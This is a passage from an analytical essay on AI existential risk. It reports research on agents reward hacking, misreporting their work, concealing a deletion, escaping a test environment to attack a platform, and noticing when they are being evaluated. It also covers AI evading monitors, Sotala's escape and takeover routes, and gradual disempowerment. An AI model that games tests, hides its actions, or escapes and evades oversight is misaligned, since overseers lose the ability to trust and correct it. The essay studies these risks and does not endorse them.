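AI agents already chase proxies, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (东方财富网, 2026) gives a well-known example from July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information that would help them in a cybersecurity test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board.

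How often agents cheat varies widely from model to model. In tests by the security startup Gray Swan, published in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test it describes, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

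Cheating rates differ almost eightyfold between models, which suggests that developers can do a great deal about cheating and counts against the more pessimistic readings of Part I. But a cheating rate is itself a proxy, since a model could score well either because it does not cheat or because it cheats only where the test would not detect it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which helps. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model in the same series, warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that, according to Christiano, AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator.

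Other tests found more widespread cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) makes correlated failure, in which many systems go wrong together, more plausible. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate get away with a cheat went on to cheat themselves. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Seeing a bad example was enough to lead agents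 to cheat, even without a common plan or a hidden wish for power.

Cheating can also carry over from trivial matters to serious ones. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, so the increase might be smaller if they had less in common.

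All this is good evidence for the first step in Part I, that systems trained on a score will sometimes pursue the score at the expense of the task, but not that people will permanently lose control. Gray Swan, the institute and Vaid found the cheating in tests they had set up themselves, and no agent gained lasting power from those tests. The attack on Hugging Face reached beyond a test, but breaking into one company is far less than taking lasting control of a society. Whether people could keep correcting such failures across a whole economy is a separate dispute. Wanting a high score is also different from wanting influence. An AI that cares only about its score has no obvious reason to seek military power, although it might have a reason to control whoever does the grading.

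### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano has become much more worried since 2019. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the real figure was lower because governments might slow development.

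He gave shorter-term figures in an interview that month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. These figures are one well-informed person's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

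The danger Christiano stresses has changed as well. In 2019 he described AI spreading throughout society before humans lost control. In 2026 he was most concerned about a rapid intelligence explosion in which AI companies would lose control of the systems they were building. The two views are consistent, because the 2019 post already allowed for a fast takeoff. But the new figures provide little evidence for the slower scenario. Someone who rules out a fast takeoff should heavily discount his three-year forecast, but his 2019 arguments about proxies and training remain about as strong as they were.

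## The view that people can lose control even if AI does what it is told

In Christiano's and Critch's stories, something is wrong with the AI systems' aims, and people cannot correct it in time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) do not assume this in *Position*, the conference version of their paper on gradual disempowerment. In their account, people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions faithfully, because the institutions giving the instructions would no longer need most people for anything.

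### Why institutions serve people

People control their institutions partly through deliberate choices, such as voting out a government or no longer buying from a company they dislike. But institutions also serve people because they cannot run without people's cooperation. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept. Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Books and songs spread only if people choose to pass them on.

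The argument begins with AI becoming a cheaper or better choice than a person for almost every role, including management and research. Each replacement makes an institution a little less dependent on people. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less influence because they have little to spend without wages and no leverage beyond the vote over a state that does not need them.

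Competition makes it hard to keep people in charge, as in Critch's production web, because companies and countries that do so fall behind those that do not. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully independent machines. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

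AI may also worsen faults that institutions already have. A news site that earns money from attention has always had a reason to publish alarming stories, and software that tests thousands of versions of each story will find versions that are more alarming. This is close to Christiano's worry about proxies, except that the AI is doing exactly what the site's owner asked.

Finally, losing control of one system makes it harder for people to keep control of the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes political decisions and cultural stories, and that changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. People who have lost economic power therefore cannot count on regaining it through politics.

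### A state that no longer depends on wages

Taxes show how this could happen. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from taxes on workers' wages and spending and $20 billion from taxes on companies. If a tenth of all workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose about 8 percent of its revenue, compared with 2 percent if companies moved a tenth of their business abroad.

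Then AI takes over most work. Taxes bring in $190 billion from AI companies and $10 billion from the remaining workers. The same strike would now cost the government 0.5 percent of its revenue, and the same move abroad would cost it 9.5 percent. The government collects twice as much as before and could easily afford generous pensions for everyone, but it has far more reason to worry about what the companies want than what workers want.

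Citizens can still vote for a party that promises to raise taxes on the companies, but the companies can spend heavily to dissuade them, using AI to write a different message for each voter. If people protest, the government can send automated police. Human officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines that always obey removes one of the oldest limits on a government's power. The government then passes laws that suit the companies, their share of the economy grows, and the next government depends on them even more.

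States that live on oil money are a partial precedent. Many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway is also rich in oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before the oil money arrived. So a government can keep listening to its people even after it stops needing their taxes. This is a reason to decide, while taxes on wages still fund the state, who will own and tax AI.

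### Harms that build up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent version of gradual failure. It distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

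She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake news and fake recordings are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Governments that might have worked together are too busy with their own emergencies, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

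Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because the world recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario needs further explanation of why the survivors could never rebuild.

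It also differs from gradual disempowerment in how it ends. Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down after a triggering event, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could keep working smoothly and might even be rich. Evidence that modern states recover well from shocks would count against her scenario but would hardly affect theirs.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could compound. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has the limitless ambitions of the classic takeover story. In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms that do much more damage together than they would separately, and the total could amount to an existential catastrophe.

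Bales's argument depends mostly on the second claim, that some harms weaken a society's general ability to deal with problems. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, and repeated emergencies use up money and attention. Rich people who can buy their way out of trouble have less reason to fix it, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

A made-up example shows how suddenly problems could overwhelm a country if they also weaken its ability to respond. Suppose a country has 100 units of capacity a year for dealing with problems, and it faces five problems that each require 15. All five require 75, which the country can manage. But suppose each problem also removes a tenth of the country's remaining capacity. With four problems, it needs 60 units and still has about 66. With five, it needs 75 and has only about 59, so it can no longer cope, even though the fifth problem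 is no worse than the others.

From there, Bales sees three paths to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries might gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems serving competing groups might come to make all the important decisions, leaving nobody in control of society's overall direction. Or a disordered society might fall to an AI takeover that a healthy one would have stopped. Because of this last path, anything that makes gradual harm more likely also makes takeover easier.

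Bales wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and he deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. For example, he sets aside the chance that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. He also notes that one harm can reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to stricter regulation. His model therefore identifies connections to watch for, but it should not be used to estimate probabilities.

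### A model of slowly spreading resistance

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, has tried to model gradual loss of control mathematically. The model covers only the work that AI does in building more AI. It divides this into cooperative work, which makes the next systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same kind.

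Three processes determine whether cooperative or uncooperative systems spread. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. People and cooperative AIs find and fix some of the bad behavior. AI also becomes harder to monitor as it grows more complex, and uncooperative systems work to evade their monitors.

A much simpler version shows why leakage matters. Let *q* be the uncooperative share of the work, *l* the leakage rate and *c* the fraction of uncooperative work that people catch and correct. If cooperative and uncooperative work reproduce equally well, the uncooperative share in the next generation is (1 − *c*) × (*q* + *l*(1 − *q*)). With 5 percent leakage and no correction, this share eventually approaches 100 percent, because some cooperative work becomes uncooperative in every generation and never changes back. If people correct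 20 percent of the uncooperative work, the share settles at about 17 percent, and if they correct 40 percent, it settles at about 7 percent.

In EleutherAI's full model, the uncooperative share starts at 5 percent and, on the central estimates, settles at about 25 percent. The group treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls that line somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage rate, roughly tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each keep the share just under the line. The central path crosses the line more than a year after AI begins to contribute as much as people to building AI, but people don't hand over control at either point or at any other single moment.

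People would get some warning, but it would not be reliable. The uncooperative share stayed low in 35 percent of the futures that EleutherAI sampled. It stayed low in 60 percent of the futures where observed misbehavior was no higher than today's at the point when AI's contribution matched people's, and in 29 percent of the rest. For every good path, there was also a bad one that looked almost identical from outside.

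These numbers depend on the assumption that all AI misbehavior helps produce more misbehavior in later systems. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehavior spreads this way, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5 percent instead of 25 percent, which is enough to turn a high-risk future into a fairly safe one.

The model also describes AI that resists oversight, so it applies more directly to Christiano's influence-seeking systems than to AI that does what it is told. EleutherAI thinks someone might adapt it to track gradual disempowerment but has not tried. None of these works contains a comparable model of the economic and political process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

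### Collusion, resistance and loyal advisers

The economist Tyler Cowen called the paper one of the smarter arguments he had seen but was "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He also expected AI to be cheap and widely owned, with plenty of checks and balances. He pointed out that any lone person is already almost powerless against a society united against them, yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He thought AIs in China and America seemed unlikely to collude with each other, and he saw no real argument that enough AIs would collude against humans.

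Gradual disempowerment does not require collusion, because companies can each replace their workers without consulting anybody. The point about collusion would be a strong objection to a story about an AI uprising. Horses were replaced when cars and tractors became cheaper, without anybody conspiring against them, although people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares in companies. The argument also does not require that people were ever in control, only that institutions have had to respond to them and could stop having to.

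Cowen's point about ownership is more damaging. If most people own a meaningful share of the AI economy, companies and governments will still need their consent even when nobody needs their labor. Cheap copies of AI models do not guarantee broad ownership, since the profits might go to whoever owns the chips or the land, or whoever has the customers. Whether ownership will be broad is an open question, but the argument is much weaker if it is.

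Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual failure include only feedback that speeds the process up. In his view, they show societies sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition, when history suggests that people would notice and fight back. He compares expectations about AI to those behind a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. People might likewise organize, strike or vote for restrictions well before the effects they expect from AI arrive.

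This is a real gap, though the objection is strongest if people react early. In the tax example, a strike hurts the government badly at first and hardly at all later. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would make everything turn out well, and he thinks the conflict over AI might itself cause some of the worst disruption.

Another objection is that AI that really does what people want would warn them that they were losing control. Someone could ask a loyal and very capable AI adviser whether a new law would weaken their position, and it would tell them. It could also negotiate for them, follow politics more closely than any citizen has time to, and help large groups agree on a plan. People might then have more influence than they do now.

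A warning is not enough if competition keeps everyone from acting on it. Every government might know that automating its army and civil service will make it less answerable to its citizens, yet do so anyway because its rivals will. AI advisers could help here too, by working out a treaty and checking that everyone keeps to it. It is harder to guarantee that ordinary people will be well represented, because a company's AI also represents its owner faithfully, and the company can pay for much more of it. How much loyal AI would protect people therefore depends on whether it improves cooperation faster than it intensifies competition. Kulveit and colleagues are right that obedient AI is not enough to solve the problem, but it would surely make the problem easier to solve.

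### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who later helped write the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon comparison, questions whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compared humans to the aristocrats who lost power during the Industrial Revolution. Many of them went on living well, and most other people gained. He argued that humans and AIs could likewise both benefit from trade despite having different goals, and that the AIs' interests might deserve moral weight.

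Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did nearly everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. He noted that retired people already live on savings, investments and government support without selling their labor, and that the law protects them although the rest of society could easily overpower them. Turner doubted that human laws could bind superintelligent AIs any more than chimpanzees could have used a law to keep humans out of their forests. He added that if AIs earned better returns on capital than people did, they would eventually own nearly all capital.

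Both could be right about the money. Suppose people own 90 percent of the world's capital and it grows by 3 percent a year, while AIs own 10 percent and theirs grows by 8 percent. After a century, people's share has fallen to about 7 percent, but they are 19 times as rich. If the law still protects them, this looks like the comfortable retirement Barnett describes, but if it doesn't, the AIs can take what people still own.

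The aristocrats' case is less reassuring than it seems, because they still lived in a society that needed people, and they could work in it. Retired people also depend on younger relatives and voters who expect to grow old themselves. Barnett shows that losing relative power need not make anyone poorer, but he does not explain what would keep the protections in place for centuries once the people they protect cannot enforce them.

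Whether his peaceful future counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on whose future matters. Kasirzadeh notes that Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, while she follows Ord in speaking of humanity. A flourishing civilization of AIs in which humans had no say could fulfill the potential Bostrom had in mind but might still be a catastrophe on Ord's definition.

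### When the loss becomes permanent

Even on Ord's definition, a loss of influence counts only if it is permanent, because groups and whole nations have lost nearly all their political power and later regained it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places the point of no return where people can no longer contest decisions. They might keep their votes and formal authority after real power had moved to automated processes that do not respond to them. So elections alone would not prove that people still had control. A better test is whether a large majority that wanted to change course could do so against the wishes of the most powerful institutions, and survive the change. Citizens would have very little control left if they could vote to shut down their country's automated ministries but would starve within a month of doing so.

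The best argument that people would lose control permanently is that AI would remove the usual way of regaining it. Dictatorships have often fallen when workers went on strike or soldiers refused to shoot. Rulers who do not need workers or soldiers have less to fear from either. Bales adds that people might live tolerable lives in the resulting society and still have lost a much better future for good.

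But if AI does what it is told, someone still has the authority to change its instructions. The loss of control would be permanent only if those people never wanted to give power back, or if competition never let them. Either might be true for decades, but it is harder to show that they would never change their minds or reach an agreement with their rivals. The case that AI could greatly reduce most people's influence is therefore considerably stronger than the case that the reduction would be permanent, and any estimate of the existential risk from gradual disempowerment should account for both.

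### Evidence from work and from conversations with AI

If people are becoming less necessary to the economy, wages should make up a shrinking part of national income. In the United States, the share of gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits has fallen since around 1970, to roughly half. This decline fits the argument, but it began decades before modern AI existed, so AI may explain only a small part of it. Employees also still earn about half of all income, so the government depends on them a great deal.

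Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI. Two of the four work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Asking for help did not count by itself, nor did losing a skill such as navigating without GPS.

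Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of elaborate conspiracies. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it.

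Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over that time, rising sharply around June 2025. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its assistant to please users might train it to take over their decisions. This is a problem for the hope that AI advisers will protect people's independence. A system that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training neither strongly favored nor reliably discouraged such behavior.

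The upward trend may not reflect a change in how people use AI. Users who rate conversations are not typical, and the mix of people doing so may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. The study covers only one company's product. It examines each conversation separately, so it usually does not show what people did afterwards, and its low rates of actual harm are probably underestimates.

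The study mainly measures whether individuals think and act for themselves in particular situations. Someone could rely on Claude to write every message to a partner and still vote, earn a wage and go on strike, while another person could use AI and think entirely for themselves in a country that no longer needed anything from its citizens. The wage share is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, but its decline shows at most that workers' influence has begun to fall. Neither the study nor the wage share can show whether people could still regain lost influence.

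## The view that many separate routes make catastrophe likely

Someone could doubt each of these stories and still think AI will probably end in catastrophe, because only one of them has to come true. An old car with many worn parts will probably break down this year, even if each part will probably last the year.

If independent routes to catastrophe have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With ten routes at 5 percent each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, which leaves about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. With twenty routes, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 64 percent.

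If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5 percent chance of happening, refuting one of them lowers the total risk only from about 40 percent to 37 percent. But the total would be 5 percent if the ten could only happen together.

The best reason to expect many separate routes to catastrophe is that people will use advanced AI for almost everything. It could go wrong in an army, a laboratory, a stock market or a ministry, and a safeguard that works in one may do nothing in the others.

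### Many ways to gain power and to get free

Sotala began his 2016 series with the common criticism that the takeover story requires a long chain of events. He replied that many of these events have substitutes, so blocking one pathway is not enough. In 2018 he listed alternative ways an AI could become capable of enormous harm and alternative ways it could come to act without human control.

An AI could become capable by improving itself, by designing faster hardware to run on, or because somebody finds an efficient algorithm when plenty of computing power is already available. People could also gradually hand over power to AIs. Or an AI could be unremarkable at most things but excellent at one dangerous thing, such as designing viruses, breaking into computers or manipulating people. Sotala calls these "crucial capabilities". How good the AI would have to be depends on the world's defenses,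 and it might not need to be superhuman, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal can already start a world war.

Getting free might be easy too. An AI could escape through a technical flaw or by persuading someone to let it out, but its owners might also release it deliberately. They might want the profits, want to use it to commit a crime, believe it deserves freedom, or be dying and hope it can save them. They might also overestimate how safe it is. Even a confined AI could be in charge. If a company's AI adviser has never been wrong, managers won't want to risk their jobs by overruling it.

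Counting every entry, Sotala's summary lists nine sources of capability and nine ways to become autonomous, which makes 81 combinations. Many of these share a part, so they are not independent routes. If each of the 18 entries had an independent 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 37 percent for each list, and the chance of at least one from both lists would be about 14 percent. Having many ways to take each step makes a takeover much more likely than a single detailed story suggests, but an AI still has to take both steps and have a reason to do harm.

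Sotala also argues that a hostile AI might act before it was sure of winning. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 60 percent chance next year if no rival AI struck first, but it is 90 percent sure that one will. Waiting then gives it only a 6 percent chance, so it acts now. In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many systems reason like this, and several do terrible damage before people contain them.

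Those AIs could cause a catastrophe with what Sotala calls a "major strategic advantage", which falls short of the decisive strategic advantage needed to dominate the world. Including them adds many routes to catastrophe, but most lead to disasters that people could recover from, and only disasters with permanent results count toward existential risk.

### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

The same event can look likely or unlikely depending on how someone lists its causes. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, an early post on LessWrong, uses the example of Mary going shopping. The trip sounds likely if she will go whenever she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a coffee machine. It sounds less likely when described as requiring that she have money, that she need something and that the shop be open. A commenter pointed out that any yes-or-no outcome can logically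 be described in either way.

The post mainly objected that people who listed many routes to an AI disaster didn't mention an assumption that all the routes shared. Every route it discussed required AI to improve itself explosively, so the combined probability of the routes could not exceed the probability of that one assumption. This was a good objection to the case as it then stood. Christiano's account and the gradual disempowerment argument answer much of it, because neither requires an intelligence explosion, although both still require AI that can do most of what people do.

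*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* lists steps to disaster. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that by 2070 all six of the following will be true:

- People can affordably build AI that plans, understands the value of power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
- They have strong incentives to build and use it.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
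- Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- The loss is an existential catastrophe.

He estimates the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the estimates. The result was about 5 percent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. Small increases in each estimate can double the result. Six conditions at 61 percent each give about 5 percent, and six at 69 percent give about 11 percent.

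Carlsmith's conditions are broad enough to include many routes to catastrophe. The fifth, for example, covers both one AI seizing power in a week and thousands of AIs gaining it over decades. But his figure covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions. He says AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so his 5 or 10 percent is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

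Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed about fifteen things that have to go right for humanity to survive, rather than conditions for catastrophe. He was responding to people who thought he was predicting a narrow, improbable disaster, and he argued that survival was the unlikely outcome. His list has three headings. The world has to leave some careful organization enough time to build safe AI and use it well. Researchers have to solve alignment and see every lethal problem early enough to fix it. The organization has to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs, and keep its technology from leaking. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent, without counting deliberate misuse.

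Soares can put the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent without thinking that any one of the three headings is hopeless. If each had a 46 percent chance of going well, given that the others had, the chance of all three going well would be about 10 percent.

Suppose someone who knows very little lists four items and gives each a 50 percent chance. The risk of disaster is about 6 percent if all four must go wrong to cause it, and about 94 percent if all four must go right to prevent it. The person knows equally little in both cases, and nearly all of the difference comes from the choice of list.

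If the probabilities are right, listing the conditions for disaster gives the same risk as listing the ways to be safe. Suppose a disaster requires that an AI is misaligned, which has a 50 percent chance, and that nobody then stops it, which has a 40 percent chance. The risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. The ways to be safe are that the AI is aligned, which has a 50 percent chance, or that it is misaligned but somebody stops it, which has a 30 percent chance. These add up to 80 percent, which leaves the same 20 percent risk.

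Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how failures work. Carlsmith describes a chain of steps to catastrophe that any one success would break, while Soares lists failures that would each be enough to cause it. A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares's list depends on the unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. If people could beat the first few such systems, leaked technology or a gullible manager might cause only limited harm. Soares allows that some items can make up for others, since a very good technical solution might work even in a badly run company.

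He also admits that the items are correlated. A civilization competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose survival requires fifteen things to go right, and there is a 10 percent chance that humanity is competent. Each thing has a 99 percent chance of going right if humanity is competent and a 50 percent chance otherwise. The chance of survival is then about 8.6 percent, nearly all of it from the competent case. Raising the average chance for each item, about 55 percent, to the fifteenth power would instead give roughly one in 8,000.

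As Soares says, listing more problems cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His pessimism therefore depends much more on that judgment, for which he cites the American government's handling of COVID-19, than on the length of the list. His title calls ruin disjunctive, but anyone who expects governments and companies to take AI much more seriously than they took the pandemic has reason to reject most of the list at once.

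### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask skeptics to say how humanity will survive. Their argument for doom has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers identify two main ways each could be false.

AI might never become powerful enough to threaten human survival, because the science is too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau"). Or AI might become that powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals are compatible with human survival ("alignment") or because people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals are not ("oversight").

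They then raise difficulties for each. A technical plateau would have to last for thousands of years, despite the money and talent going into AI. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would require nearly every government to give up something very valuable, though a frightening accident might persuade them. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources, and AIs may resent people's plans to control them.

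Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight is that small risks accumulate. Every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and has to keep working for as long as dangerous AI exists. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of disaster over a thousand years is 63 percent. But if safety improves quickly enough, the total stays limited. A risk that starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade adds up to only about 18 percent, however long it continues. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety would improve so steadily, because each new ability might bring a dangerous period before safety research caught up.

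To estimate the probability of doom, they multiply the chances that the four stories fail, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed already. These are their examples, with the chance that each story succeeds:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
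| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Someone who gives each story between 5 and 25 percent should put the risk between about 32 and 81 percent. (The preprint has 24 percent as the lower figure, which is roughly what five stories at 25 percent would give.)

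They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories. To get the risk below 1 percent with four equal chances, each story needs about a 68 percent chance of success. That is quite optimistic for oversight, even if it may not sound extreme for alignment or oversight considered alone, because oversight would have to control AI in a world where the science worked, no ban held, and the most powerful systems turned out to have dangerous goals.

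They count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful choice over one's own life as "existential". Unlike the usual definition, theirs excludes futures in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives. Including such futures would raise all their figures.

Dung, a philosopher who has written his own argument for AI doom, replied that this method tends to overestimate the risk because people may survive in a way nobody listed. For example, many misaligned superhuman AIs might keep one another in check without human oversight. Listing routes to destruction instead underestimates the risk if a route is missing. He proposes using survival stories to find an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories to find a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

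The test is useful because it exposes contradictions, such as accepting both Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 percent by 2070 and the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent over thousands of years. But Dung's bounds hold only if the estimates for the listed stories are sound. Overestimating the probability of one route to destruction would make the lower bound too high, even if many other routes were missing from the list.

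In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted a fifth survival story, in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones, and agreed that their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is in principle an upper bound. If the fifth story had a 20 percent chance of working after the others had failed, the moderate optimist's estimate would fall from 6.25 percent to 5. They doubt that their estimate is far too high, and compare their list of stories to a host's list of reasons a friend might not come to a party. If the host has listed illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter, a friend who doesn't come probably has one of those reasons. But people know much more about why friends miss parties than about how civilizations survive AI, so the comparison gives weak support for the authors' confidence that their list is nearly complete.

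### The multiple stage fallacy

Chains like Carlsmith's can also make a disaster look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy", and Max Harms, a researcher at his institute, quotes his account of it in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. People who break an event into stages often forget that there may be a way around one of them. They do not adjust their estimates for later stages enough to reflect the earlier ones having happened. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything seem improbable.

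For example, suppose an event's true probability is 90 percent, and a skeptic divides it into 24 steps. Giving each step a 95 percent chance sounds generous, but multiplying them together gives 29 percent. To get the right answer, the skeptic would have to give each step about 99.6 percent.

In a well-known case from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put the odds at 50 percent for each stage, which made Trump's overall chance about 2 percent, but Trump won. A candidate who has already survived three stages is much stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds at the later stages should have been far better than 50 percent.

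Defenders of the method reply that multiplying is valid because it follows from a theorem. The chance that events A, B and C all happen equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. If the answer is wrong, either one of the inputs was wrong or one of the stages wasn't necessary. Defenders add that avoiding stages altogether is also risky, because people can overlook how many things a vivid story needs.

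The missing alternatives may matter less for Carlsmith than his critics suggest. Power-seeking AI could take over even if most of his conditions fail, but it is hard to describe a likely way this would happen. Some critics, however, expect a takeover even without strong incentives to build the kind of AI he describes. He anticipated some of these worries and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises.

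Failing to change one's mind enough is probably the bigger problem. Several reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities, and those who gave high figures for some premises tended to give high figures for others. There were too few reviewers to prove much, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps will probably think both that alignment is hard and that a takeover would succeed.

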